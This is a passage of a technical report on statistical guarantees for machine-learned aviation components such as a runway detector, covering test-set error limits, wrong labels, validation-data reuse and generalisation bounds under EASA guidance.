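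The limit from the coin argument depends only on the number of images, the number of misses and δ, so a network with a billion weights and a rule with two get the same guarantee from the same result. *Generalization in Deep Learning* points out more generally that, once the model, the data set and the operating distribution are given, the generalisation gap is a definite number that doesn't depend on the other models training might have produced.

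Bounds from training data, by contrast, have to cover the whole model class. Dziugaite (2017) noted in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that many of these bounds are numerically vacuous for networks with far more weights than training examples. In 2024, the MLEAP project computed several on aviation examples and obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks.

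This is why EASA's concept paper points applicants to bounds from the testing phase and cites Kawaguchi for them. Kawaguchi is a sensible reference for the principle, but the formula given there is a Bernstein-type bound. An applicant who counts hits and misses will get a tighter bound from the exact limit, without having to assume a variance. The MLEAP report recommends statistical hypothesis tests as a supplement to generalisation bounds, and the exact limit is one such test in another form.

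### Errors measured in metres

The error in the runway's estimated position may matter more to a pilot than the error in pixels. Suppose the system converts the corners into a position, and the average error over 10,000 test images is 2 metres. If no error can exceed B metres, Hoeffding's margin is B times larger than before. For B = 100, the margin is 1.22 metres, which gives an upper limit of 3.22 metres on the average error. For B = 1,000, the same test results give a margin of 12.2 metres.

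Bernstein's inequality is much less sensitive to B. If the standard deviation of the errors is at most 3 metres, the margin for B = 100 shrinks to 0.09 metres. However, the developer can't simply measure that limit on the test set and has to know it from other evidence. A variant, the empirical Bernstein bound, uses the measured variance instead and gives a margin of about 0.17 metres here.

All of these formulas fail if the error has no upper limit. The developer can make them valid by counting every error above 100 metres as 100 metres, but the guarantee then covers only the average of the capped errors. An error of 5 kilometres counts the same as an error of 100 metres.

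Bounding how often the error is too large is usually better than bounding the average error. The developer picks a tolerance, say 10 metres, counts the images whose error exceeds it, and applies the exact limit to that count. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) does this for control systems. It estimates the region in which a system's state should remain, draws new scenarios, counts how many leave the region, and converts the count into a bound on the true rate.

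The developer doesn't need to pick the tolerance in advance. If the largest error in 2,995 test images is 14 metres, then with 95% confidence at most one operational image in 1,000 has an error above 14 metres. This holds for any distribution of errors, including unbounded ones, but it doesn't limit how large the error on that one image could be. Guarantees about the average size of the worst errors exist, but they have wide margins. The formula in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* for the average over the worst 10% of cases has a margin ten times wider than Hoeffding's, or 12.2 metres here.

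### When the labels are wrong

So far, a "miss" has meant that the detector's output differed too much from the label. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 test labels (0.5%) are wrong by more than ten pixels and the rest are exact. The company wants to show that its detector misses on fewer than one image in 1,000.

No prediction can be within five pixels of both a wrong label and the true corner, so any hit counted on a wrongly labelled image is really a miss. A real miss can go uncounted only on one of the 50 wrongly labelled images. The number of real misses is therefore at least 50 minus the counted misses, and at most 50 plus the counted misses.

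| Counted misses | Real misses | 95% limit if the labels were right | 95% limit that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.03% | 0.63% |
| 20 | 30 to 70 | 0.29% | 0.85% |
| 50 | 0 to 100 | 0.63% | 1.18% |

The detector with the perfect score has reproduced all of the annotators' mistakes. A detector that never really missed would have 50 counted misses and look worse. A result of 20 counted misses is evidence against the company's target, because the detector has really missed on at least 30 images, three times as many as a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce on average.

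If 0.5% of the labels stay wrong, the guaranteed limit settles at the counted error rate plus 0.5 percentage points as the test set grows, so a larger test set can't bring it below 0.5%. The company could claim a lower limit by showing that the detector doesn't repeat the annotators' mistakes. All 50 counted misses in the last row would then come from wrong labels, and the limit would drop to about 0.03%. But a detector trained on labels from the same annotators probably repeats some of their mistakes.

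Someone has to check the labels on a random sample of all the test images, hits as well as misses. Rechecking only the misses finds only the wrong labels that the detector disagreed with. In the second row, that would leave at least 30 wrong labels in place and make the result look even better. The sample-size table applies to labels too, so showing that fewer than one in 10,000 is wrong takes about 30,000 checked labels without a mistake. For runway position, it may be easier to compute the correct answer from surveyed runway coordinates and a precise record of where the aircraft was.

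### Making the test the core of certification

Outside aviation, several researchers want regulators to build approval around tests of this kind. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed using error bounds for learned components in the hazard analysis of the whole system. They noted that this would be more ambitious than current practice for conventional car software, which doesn't require estimates of failure probabilities. They hoped complexity-based bounds for deep networks would soon be good enough to use, but the MLEAP results suggest this was optimistic.

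Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, dropped the complexity bounds and relied on the test alone. They criticised the draft EU AI Act for demanding, in their view, extensive documentation but no testable level of quality. Instead, they asked for a definition of the application domain precise enough to sample from, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a statistical test on independent random samples. They argued that a risk analyst takes the probability of failure as given in ordinary engineering, but for a learned model should set it as a target the model must meet.

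Nessler and colleagues also insist that the test samples be drawn after training. They argue that a fixed test set for certification will sooner or later leak into development, if only through what the engineers remember about it. Mathematically, the test data only need to have no influence on the model, so images locked away before training would also qualify, but fresh samples are much easier to defend to an auditor. Nessler and colleagues accept that the number of samples will often be large. They allow some synthetic data, or heavier sampling of critical conditions with a matching correction to the metric, if the applicant can justify it mathematically.

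TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has turned the proposal into an audit scheme, which *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes with a worked example. A classifier must be right at least 90% of the time, and in the test it is right 94% of the time. With 100 samples this is not enough, because a classifier with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well with a probability of 11.7%. With 200 samples the probability falls to 3.2%, below the usual threshold of 5%, and the classifier passes. The test is another use of the exact limit, since the upper limit on the error is 11.5% with 100 samples and 9.6% with 200, against an allowed 10%. The white paper states its hypotheses in terms of the observed accuracy, which is already known, although the test concerns the true accuracy. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have also seen mistakes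 in practice, including test sets too small to support any confident conclusion.

The scheme is not specific to aviation, and its certificate doesn't count as the formal conformity assessment under the AI Act. But a minimum performance requirement would fix a weakness in EASA's objective LM-14, under which an applicant may check a bound against the same test data that produced it. If the requirement comes from the risk analysis, the model is tested against a threshold that doesn't depend on the test data.

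Applicants would probably need several such requirements, and each additional test on the same data adds another chance to pass by luck. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed risk among the tests. If the runway detector needed a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of ten conditions, such as rain, dusk and low sun, each test would run at 99.5% confidence. Each condition would then require 5,296 images without a miss, or about 53,000 images in all.

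## Choosing a model with validation data

When a company trains twenty detectors and keeps the one with the fewest misses on 10,000 validation images, that detector usually did best partly by luck, so its validation error tends to be lower than its operational error. The formulas for test data don't apply to the validation error, because the company used the same images to choose the detector.

### Why the winner looks too good

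If 1,000 classifiers each decide by coin toss whether an image contains a runway, every one has a true accuracy of 50%. Their scores on 1,000 images will spread around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.5 · 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 such scores is typically a little over three standard deviations above the average, so the best classifier will score about 55% on these images but about 50% on 1,000 new ones.

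The same thing happens with real detectors. Suppose all twenty miss on exactly 1% of operational images and their misses are unrelated. A typical detector will miss on about 100 of the 10,000 validation images, but the best will miss on only about 81. Picking it does no harm, since the others are no better, but the reported error of 0.81% is too low. The effect is usually smaller in practice, because detectors trained on the same photographs tend to fail on the same difficult images. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) reports this pattern among the leading entries in a contest to predict the quality of photographs.

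### Candidates fixed in advance

The correction is simple if the company has a complete list of candidates before it sees any validation score. For a single candidate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap larger than ε, in either direction, to 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of k candidates has such a gap is no more than the sum of the k separate chances, whether or not their errors are related. This step is called the union bound, and it gives:

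P(some candidate's gap exceeds ε) ≤ 2k · e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin:

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

With a confidence of 1 − δ, all k gaps are within this margin at once, so the margin holds for the chosen model however the company picks it from the list. The company can correct the exact binomial limit in the same way, by dividing δ by k. The table shows both for 10,000 validation images and 95% confidence.

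| Candidates | Hoeffding margin, in percentage points | Exact limit for a winner with 20 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.29% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.44% |
| 1 million | 3.0 | 0.55% |

(The margin for one candidate was 1.22 points in the previous section, which counted only gaps in the dangerous direction.)

The number of images needed grows slowly with the number of candidates, k, because k appears only inside a logarithm. To keep the margin at 1.4 points with 1,000 candidates, the company would need about 29,000 images instead of 10,000.

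The list of candidates has to include every model the company could have picked. Training programs often save a copy of the weights after each pass through the training data, and early stopping keeps the copy with the lowest validation error. Twenty training runs with 200 saved copies each give 4,000 candidates and a margin of 2.4 points. Counting the copies is enough here because the training runs would have produced the same copies without the validation images. It is not enough if the program also lowers the learning rate whenever the validation error stops falling, because the validation images then influence all the later weights.

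Aviation applicants already come close to fixing such a list in advance. Under objective LM-02 in EASA's *Concept Paper*, they record before training how they will select the model and set its hyperparameters (choices such as the learning rate and the number of layers). A plan that named every combination to be tried would be a fixed list of candidates.

### When earlier scores shape the next candidate

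The union bound over the trained candidates fails if the company uses earlier scores to build a new candidate. Suppose the company keeps the 500 or so coin-tossing classifiers that scored above 50% on the 1,000 images, and builds a new classifier that gives their majority answer. The 500 averaged about 51.3% purely by luck. Voting combines their small advantages, so the new classifier will be right on about 71% of the same images, but it will still be right on only half of new images. That gap is about 21 percentage points, while the formula allows only 7.3 for 1,001 candidates and 1,000 images.

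Blum and Hardt describe this procedure as an attack on the public rankings of Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests. The attacker needs only the scores, not the data. The resulting bias grows in proportion to √(k/n), faster than the √(ln(k)/n) that the union bound allows for.

Using the same held-out data to choose a model and to measure its performance can inflate its score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* by simulating an analyst who followed ordinary practice. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a randomly chosen label. The analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training data. The classifier scored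 over 63% on the held-out data, although its true accuracy could not exceed 50%. Cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and validation data, would not have helped, because the analyst would still have chosen the attributes and checked the result with the same data.

### Whether counting cycles is enough

Cima and colleagues say that the final bounds do not depend on how the developer carried out the training and validation cycles, "only on the number of such cycles (assuming a classical process)". They don't define a classical process, and the voting classifier shows that this can't hold for every process.

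The union bound has to cover every candidate the company might have measured, including those it never trained. Suppose the developers learn only whether each candidate passes or fails. There are then two possible second candidates, one for each result, and four possible third candidates, and the number keeps doubling with each cycle. Over twenty cycles there are about a million possible candidates, although the company trains only twenty. An exact score on 10,000 images can take 10,001 different values, so the number of possible candidates grows much faster if the developers see exact scores. Applying the union bound to all of them gives the following margins for twenty cycles, 10,000 images and 95% confidence.

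| What the developers learn after each cycle | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing until all twenty are trained | 1.8 |
| Pass or fail, and they stop at the first pass | 1.8 |
| Pass or fail, and they carry on either way | 3.0 |
| The error, rounded to a whole percentage | 6.8 |
| The exact number of misses | 9.5 |

Counting the cycles is enough in the first two rows. In the second row, the developers can reach a fifth candidate only by failing four times, so only one fifth candidate is possible.

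Automated searches for good hyperparameters usually belong in the last row, since they use exact scores to decide what to try next. A search that can only choose from a fixed grid, say 1,000 combinations of settings, can be treated differently. As Dwork and colleagues note, a bound that covers a whole class of models holds however the analyst chooses among them. The company can therefore count all 1,000 combinations, even if the search tries only fifty, and use the margin of 2.3 points.

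Counting the cycles gives no useful margin when engineers redesign a model repeatedly. In each cycle, they look at the missed images, collect more photographs like them and change the architecture, so they learn far more than a score.

The larger margins in the table are worst cases, and an ordinary search will rarely exploit the scores as efficiently as the voting classifier does. An applicant who has to prove a limit can't rely on that, but usually doesn't need to, because the guarantee from test data holds however heavily the validation images were used, provided the test set is still unused. Heavy use of the validation images only makes it more likely that the test result will be worse than the applicant expected.

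### Keeping the three data sets apart

The test set supports the guarantee only if it is separate from the data used to develop the model. Objective DM-06 requires three data sets that meet the applicant's independence requirements, but EASA would let less critical applications have an "acceptable ratio of common data" between the test set and the other two. Suppose a detector has an operational error of 1% and has memorised the 5% of test images that also appear in its training data. Its measured error on the test set will be about 0.95%. The distortion is small, but the applicant could avoid it by deleting the duplicates, so the relaxation hardly seems worth having.

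Near-duplicates are a bigger problem. Suppose the company has filmed 500 approaches, keeps 60 frames from each, and assigns a random 10% of the 30,000 frames to the test set. All but about one in 550 approaches will have frames in both the training and test sets. For nearly every test image, the training data will contain another picture of the same runway, taken within seconds of it in the same light. The test will mostly measure how well the detector recognises approaches it has already seen. The company should assign each approach to a single set, or each airport if the detector has to work at airports that are new to it.

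Information can also leak before the data is split. EASA lists rescaling the inputs by their mean and standard deviation as a normal way to prepare data. If the company calculates these two numbers from all its images, the test images influence the model, though only negligibly. Using all the images to choose the model's features is much more dangerous, as the experiment with random attributes shows.

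### Ways to reuse held-out data

Once a test set has been used, the cleanest remedy is to collect a new one. *train test split* (2025), a blog post, describes a common practice outside academia in which developers keep adding new data to the test set and move the old test data into the training set. The old data remain useful, but someone has to keep paying for new data.

The alternative is to limit what developers learn from each test. In the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, a program stands between the developer and the held-out data:

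1. The developer submits a model, and the program compares its average error on the training data with its average error on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points, the program returns the training error. The developer learns only that the two are close.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out error with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
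4. Once the budget is used up, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer can't find the held-out error by probing for the exact point where the answer changes. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment using this program, the analyst no longer overfitted to the held-out data.

However, the proven guarantee requires about 69 million held-out images for 1,000 questions, a tolerance of five percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those settings for direct use, and their proof does not cover the looser settings in their experiment.

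The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for contests, is simpler. It reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Under a version of the voting attack, its scores stayed close to the true ones, while Kaggle's usual scores quickly became too favourable. But for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 images, the theorem gives a margin of roughly 16 percentage points, even with the best step. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a randomised version with a better error rate.

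Neither margin is useful for a detector that should miss on fewer than one image in 1,000. A separate team that keeps the test images and answers only "pass" or "fail" would suit aviation better. If the project stops at the first pass, it only has to correct for the number of attempts. For example, if the company allows five attempts to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, with no misses permitted, each attempt must use 99% confidence rather than 95%, which raises the number of images from 2,995 to 4,603. The company can use the same 4,603 images every time, as long as nobody tells the developers how many images the detector missed, or which ones.

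### How much reuse has hurt in practice

In 2019, researchers published several checks on how much damage reusing test sets had done. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two public collections of labelled photographs, following the original procedures closely, and measured existing models on them. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), accuracy generally fell, but models that had done better on the old test set also did better on the new one. If the models had been adapted to the old test images, the newest ones should have lost their advantage, since their designers had had the most time to adapt them. More likely, accuracy fell because the new images were somewhat harder. Yadav and Bottou made a new test set for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found no overfitting there either.

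Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied over a hundred Kaggle contests for *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle splits each contest's held-out data in two. Contestants can check their progress repeatedly against one part, which produces the public ranking, and Kaggle uses the other part only once, for the final ranking. A contestant who had overfitted to the first part should do noticeably worse on the second, but Roelofs and colleagues found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

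Blum and Hardt analysed 1,785 submissions to the photograph contest, which used 3,600 images for the public ranking and 8,400 for the final one. The leading entries had slightly larger errors on the public images than on the final ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse sometimes does little harm because people who act only on clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. Another reason, as the title of the 2019 paper suggests, is similarity between models.

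These results are much less reassuring for an aviation applicant, who has to state how large the error is, than for someone who only wants to know which of two models is better. A bias of 0.1 percentage points would hardly count as substantial overfitting in a contest, but it would use up the entire error allowance of a detector that may fail on only one image in 1,000. Kaggle's contestants also saw only scores, whereas a company's engineers can open every test image their detector missed.

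*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes critics' argument that researchers may overfit to benchmarks over time, so that test results misrepresent what models can do. Simulations in *train test split* show that overfitting through reuse is easy to produce. The same post argues that a test set can still predict performance very well if it closely mirrors the conditions of use, and learning assurance depends on that being true.

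### What a failed test costs

Suppose the company must show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, and tests its detector on 10,500 images with five misses allowed. The detector misses on 13 images and fails. EASA allows the company to correct the data or the training, but warns that doing so "may invalidate the test data set". Whether the test set remains valid depends on what the developers learned from the test.

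Suppose the engineers look at the 13 images the detector missed. Each shows a different situation, such as fresh tyre marks across the threshold or a truck parked beside the runway. The engineers add training photographs of each situation, retrain the detector and run the same test again. It now misses none of the 10,500 images, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 0.03%. But if the detector's failures have hundreds of rare causes, the engineers have dealt with only 13 of them. Its operational error may have fallen only from 0.12% to 0.11%, which is still above the target.

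A valid second test therefore needs new images. At one minute per image, labelling 10,500 of them takes 175 hours. Collecting them takes another 1,750 flight hours if each approach supplies one independent image and an aircraft can fly six approaches an hour. The company can add the old test images to its training data.

A second test requires a correction even if it uses new images, because two tests give a detector two chances to pass by luck. To keep the overall risk of passing by luck at 5%, the company can run each test at 97.5% confidence, which takes about 11,700 images per test. It has to decide this before the first test, because if the first test already carries the full 5% risk, a second would push the total above 5%.

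Even a good detector may need that second attempt, since one with half the permitted miss rate fails the 10,500-image test 43% of the time. It therefore makes sense to plan for one from the start, either by collecting two test sets in the same flying campaign or by having a separate team report only a pass or a fail. With the separate team, a single set of 11,700 images would cover both attempts. EASA's "may" seems to allow this, but an applicant would be wise to agree it with the agency beforehand. After a reported fail, the developers would have to find the fault using only their validation images, which will be hard if those images don't include the conditions in which the detector failed.

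## Guarantees drawn from the training data

The runway detector misses the runway in only 0.1% of its training images. Because training fitted it to those images, a bound based on them has to cover every model that training could have produced, just as the union bound covered all twenty candidates.

Training chooses among far more than twenty models. A network with a million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With 100,000 training images, the union bound over all of them gives a margin of about 1,050 percentage points. Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 100% anyway. Most of the theory described below is an attempt to count the models in a way that gives a smaller margin.

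### VC dimension

Many settings of the weights give identical answers on any particular set of images, so calculating a bound only requires counting the different patterns of answers. For example, one class of rules labels an image "runway" when its average brightness exceeds a threshold, with a different rule for each threshold. There are infinitely many thresholds, but on ten images of different brightness the rules can produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns of answers.

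The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the largest number of inputs on which a model class can produce every possible pattern of yes/no answers. The brightness rules have d = 1. A threshold can put a single image on either side, but with two images, no threshold classifies the darker one as a runway and the brighter one as not a runway. Rules that use both brightness and contrast and separate the images with a straight line have d = 3. A line can split three points in all eight ways if they don't lie in a row, but no set of four points can be split in all sixteen ways. For example, no line can separate one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair.

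When the number of inputs n exceeds d, the number of achievable patterns grows much more slowly than the number of conceivable ones. It is at most (en/d)^d, where e ≈ 2.718. The operational error depends on all possible images, so the proof replaces it with the error on a second, imaginary sample of n images. The two samples together contain 2n images, on which at most (2en/d)^d patterns are achievable. The logarithm of this number, d · (ln(2n/d) + 1), replaces the ln k used for k candidates.

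VC dimension applies to yes/no answers, but the detector outputs eight numbers. The developer can still use it by asking a yes/no question about each labelled image, which is whether the model misses on it.

### The formula in EASA's guidance

For objective LM-04, EASA quotes this bound on the generalisation gap:

G < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

For a class with d = 10,000 and a gap of one percentage point, n has to be about 1.2 billion. One annotator labelling an image per minute would need roughly 12,000 years to label that many.

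The formula leaves out two constants. Vapnik's version has d · (ln(2n/d) + 1) in place of the first term and ln(4/δ) in place of the second. In the example above, including them only raises 1.2 billion to 1.35 billion, but with less data the omission is dangerous. Suppose d = 20,000 and the company has 10,000 training images. Then ln(2n/d) is zero, and the formula as printed gives a gap of at most 2.1 points with 99% confidence. Yet a class with d = 20,000 can fit any labels on some sets of 20,000 images, so a low training error may not indicate a low error on unseen images. Vapnik's version gives 141 points, which correctly guarantees nothing, since the gap cannot exceed 100 points. Its bound falls below 100 points only when n exceeds about 2.7 times d.

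Neural networks have a much larger d. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues showed in 2019 that, for common networks built from piecewise linear steps, d grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of weights. For a million weights in 20 layers, d is about 280 million, ignoring constant factors. The company would then need about 740 million images to bring the margin below 100 points, and about 37 trillion to bring it down to one point.

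EASA also considers such bounds often too loose for large models. It doesn't rule out that applicants may soon use tighter ones, and it names model compression as a possible way to obtain them.

### Networks that fit random labels

Even with better constants, the VC bound would be too loose to be useful for large networks. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a random label from its ten classes. Standard image networks still reached zero training error, but they classified only about 10% of new images correctly, no better than guessing. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks also reached zero training error but classified most new images correctly.

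A bound that depends only on the model class, the number of images and the training error is the same for both networks. To hold for the network trained on random labels, it must allow a gap of about 90 points between training and test error, so it allows the same gap for the network that generalizes well.

Using the actual images in the calculation doesn't help by itself. Rademacher complexity, a refinement of VC dimension, measures how well a class of models can fit random labels on the training images. These networks can fit them perfectly, so the bound is again vacuous. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + p weights can fit any labels on n images of p pixels. For 100,000 images of a million pixels each, 1.2 million weights are enough.

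A useful bound therefore has to account for either the model that training produced or the training method. Algorithmic stability, which measures how much the model changes when one training image changes, gives bounds based on the training method.

### Norms and margins

Some bounds depend on how much the trained network can amplify a change in its input. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which that layer can amplify a change, and the product of all the layers' norms is an upper limit for the whole network. The margin is the difference between the score for the correct answer and the highest score for any other answer. If the margins are large and the amplification is small, slightly different weights would give the same answers, so the proof can treat many neighbouring networks as one. The resulting bounds decrease as the margin and √n increase, and increase with the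 norms.

Twenty layers that can each stretch their input by a factor of 2 have norms that multiply to about a million, but the network usually stretches real images far less than this worst case.

The final report of EASA's MLEAP project, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), applied a norm-based bound by Lin and Zhang to networks that classify pictures of clothing. Before training, assuming only that no layer's norm exceeded 10, the bound was 136 for a network with five layers and 62,218 for one with eleven. With the norms measured after training, it fell to 1.77 and 147. These figures limit how much the loss used in training can differ between the training data and unseen data. For comparison, a network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of only 2.3.

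EASA warns in its summary of the project that some norm-based measures also correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network with a worse score tends to do better on new data. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter found that several norm-based bounds grew with the amount of training data, because the weight norms also grew, while the actual error on new data fell.

### Compression

If a developer can store the trained network in a file of b bits, using a format fixed before training, then it is one of at most 2^b networks. The union bound then gives a margin of

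ε = √( (b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

for the network in the file. The table shows the margin for 100,000 training images and 95% confidence.

| Size of the file | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 bytes | 5.3 |
| 1 kilobyte | 17 |
| 10 kilobytes | 53 |
| 100 kilobytes | 167 |
| 4 megabytes (a million weights, uncompressed) | 1,053 |

Engineers already shrink networks by removing weights and rounding the rest, but rarely to a few hundred bytes.

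Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in the paper EASA cites for compression, explained why networks should be compressible. They found that noise injected into one layer of a trained network fades as it passes through the later layers. Small errors in the weights fade in the same way, so a simpler set of weights can replace the original without changing most answers. Their bound improves with a larger margin and with stronger fading. It is much smaller than earlier norm-based bounds, but still vacuous for ordinary image networks.

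The theorem gives an upper bound on the compressed network's operational error. EASA's MLEAP report reverses this, bounding the original network's error using the compressed network's training error. An applicant who copied that version would claim a guarantee for a network the theorem doesn't cover.

Later work used the idea to prove meaningful bounds. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues compressed a network for ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in a thousand classes, to about 350 kilobytes and proved that its error rate was at most 96.5%. Random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound is not vacuous, but it is far too weak to support certification.

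Guarantees of this kind are stronger for language models, because they train on so much data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) derives bounds for models whose training text grows in proportion to their number of weights. The bound depends on the number of weights per token (a word or part of one), how much the loss varies, and how much accuracy is lost when the weights are rounded. As the models grow, the first stays constant and the other two shrink, so the bound on the gap between performance on training text and on unseen text shrinks too. An aviation company that trains a model with millions of weights on a few thousand photographs has far more weights than examples, which makes such a bound weaker.

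### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound covers a whole cloud of networks on average rather than a single one. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a probability distribution π over the weights, called the prior. After training, the developer picks a second distribution ρ, the posterior, typically the trained weights plus some random noise. David McAllester's version of the bound, as EASA's MLEAP report gives it, reads in this report's notation:

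E_op(ρ) ≤ E_obs(ρ, S) + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) · ln n + 8) / (2n − 1) )

Both errors are averages over networks drawn from ρ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(ρ‖π), replaces ln k and measures how far the posterior ρ has moved from the prior π. If a network works only when every weight is exactly right, ρ must be very narrow and the divergence is very large. A network that tolerates some noise in its weights allows a wider ρ and a much smaller divergence.

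In 2017, Dziugaite and Daniel Roy were the first to get a useful bound this way for a network with far more weights than training images. Their network had about 470,000 weights and was trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Starting from the trained network, they used gradient descent again to adjust the centre and width of the cloud of weights so that the bound became as small as possible.

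The divergence was 5,144, which gives a margin of about 22 percentage points under McAllester's formula. A tighter version, which uses the low training error of 2.8%, limited the operational error to 16.1%. The measured error on test data was 3.4%. Training the same network on random labels raised the divergence to about 201,000 and made the bound vacuous. The bound can therefore distinguish a network that has learned something from one that has memorised its data, which no bound based only on the model class can do.

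In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) proved bounds much closer to the measured error. They used part of the training data, such as half, to choose a good prior, so that the posterior hardly had to move from it. For recognising all ten digits, they proved an error of at most about 1.5%, when the measured error was about 1%. Much of the improvement comes from holding data back, because the bound is calculated only from images that played no part in choosing the prior. If the posterior didn't move at all, the divergence would be zero and those images would simply be a test set.

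The guarantee is also difficult to use for an aircraft because it covers a network that draws new random weights for every image. The runway detector would give slightly different corners each time it processed the same image. If the company instead installs the network at the centre of the cloud, it needs a further argument that this one network is no worse than the average. Such arguments exist, but they usually make the bound looser.

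### Whether a uniform bound can work at all

*Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) questioned the strategy of covering many models at once. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between observed and operational error for every model in some set. Critics of VC bounds had hoped to tighten them by shrinking the set to the models that training actually returns, but Nagarajan and Kolter gave examples in which even this fails.

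In one experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter, the data points lay on two spheres, one inside the other, in 1,000 dimensions, and a network was trained to identify which sphere each point was on. The trained network classified new points accurately. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, so that the labels were still correct. The network misclassified almost all of the moved points.

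The moved points are as plausible a random sample as the original ones, so a uniform bound has to hold for them too. Any set of networks the bound covers must include the trained one. The trained network's observed error on the moved points is close to 100%, but its operational error is small, so the bound must allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points.

This is a strong argument against bounds that limit the gap in both directions, but it matters less for safety. The network looks much worse on the moved points than it is, and an applicant needs protection only from samples on which the network looks better than it is. The example doesn't show that such samples are common.

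Another reply, *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020), proposed comparing the trained model with a simpler stand-in. If the stand-in belongs to a class with a good uniform bound, and the two models have similar errors, the trained model also gets a guarantee. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) considered only models with zero training error and showed that this approach works for a simple linear model. Such a bound doesn't have to cover the network in the example on the moved points, because its error there is almost 100%. Uniform convergence may well still work as an explanation, but neither reply provides a number that a company could use for its runway detector.

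### What the MLEAP project found

EASA had these bounds tried on aviation systems. Its MLEAP project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with 1.475 million euros of EU money, according to slides from EASA (2024), and one of its three tasks was generalisation. (The others were the completeness of data and robustness.) The team selected 17 bounds from the literature and worked with three applications:

- a speech recogniser for air traffic control, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong
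- the system that inspects parked aircraft for damage, with its target of 95% accuracy
- a set of 45 small networks that reproduce the tables of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones

They began with an easier problem, Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test pictures of clothing in ten classes. They built six networks with between about 570,000 and 22 million weights, and calculated the bounds once before training, from cautious assumptions, and again from the trained weights. After training, the smallest bound on the gap in the loss was 1.2, while the measured gap was at most 0.4.

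The bounds were also poor guides to design. Among the networks without convolutional layers, the smallest, with five layers, scored best on most bounds, but the team's tuning on validation data pointed to one with eleven.

The team then redesigned a convolutional network to make the bounds smaller, cutting it to 424,810 weights. (The report gives the original size as 8.3 million, but the "before" figures match a network with 1.5 million.) One PAC-Bayes bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8. With a training loss of about 0.2, that limits the operational loss to about 1, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct class. But the redesign lowered test accuracy from 91% to 89%.

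The test data support a much stronger guarantee. If the test images played no part in the design, the exact upper limit on the error rate, calculated from 10,000 of them at 95% confidence, is about 9.5% for the original network and about 11.5% for the redesigned one, so the redesign weakened this guarantee.

The table shows two of the bounds for the aviation systems, again as limits on the gap in the loss.

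| System | Weights | Lin and Zhang, before → after training | McAllester, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dent detection | 7 million | 219,999 → 4,642 | 28,372 → 15 |
| Speech recognition | 310 million | 810 → 7 | 1 million → 90 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 per network | 0.9 → 0.1 | 0.11 → 0.06 |

Even the bounds with small values have limitations. Lin and Zhang's bound, like that of Arora and colleagues, is stated in notation that omits constant and logarithmic factors, so a value calculated from it only roughly indicates the bound's size. The PAC-Bayes bounds require a loss with an upper limit, which the usual training loss for classifiers lacks unless the developer caps or rescales it.

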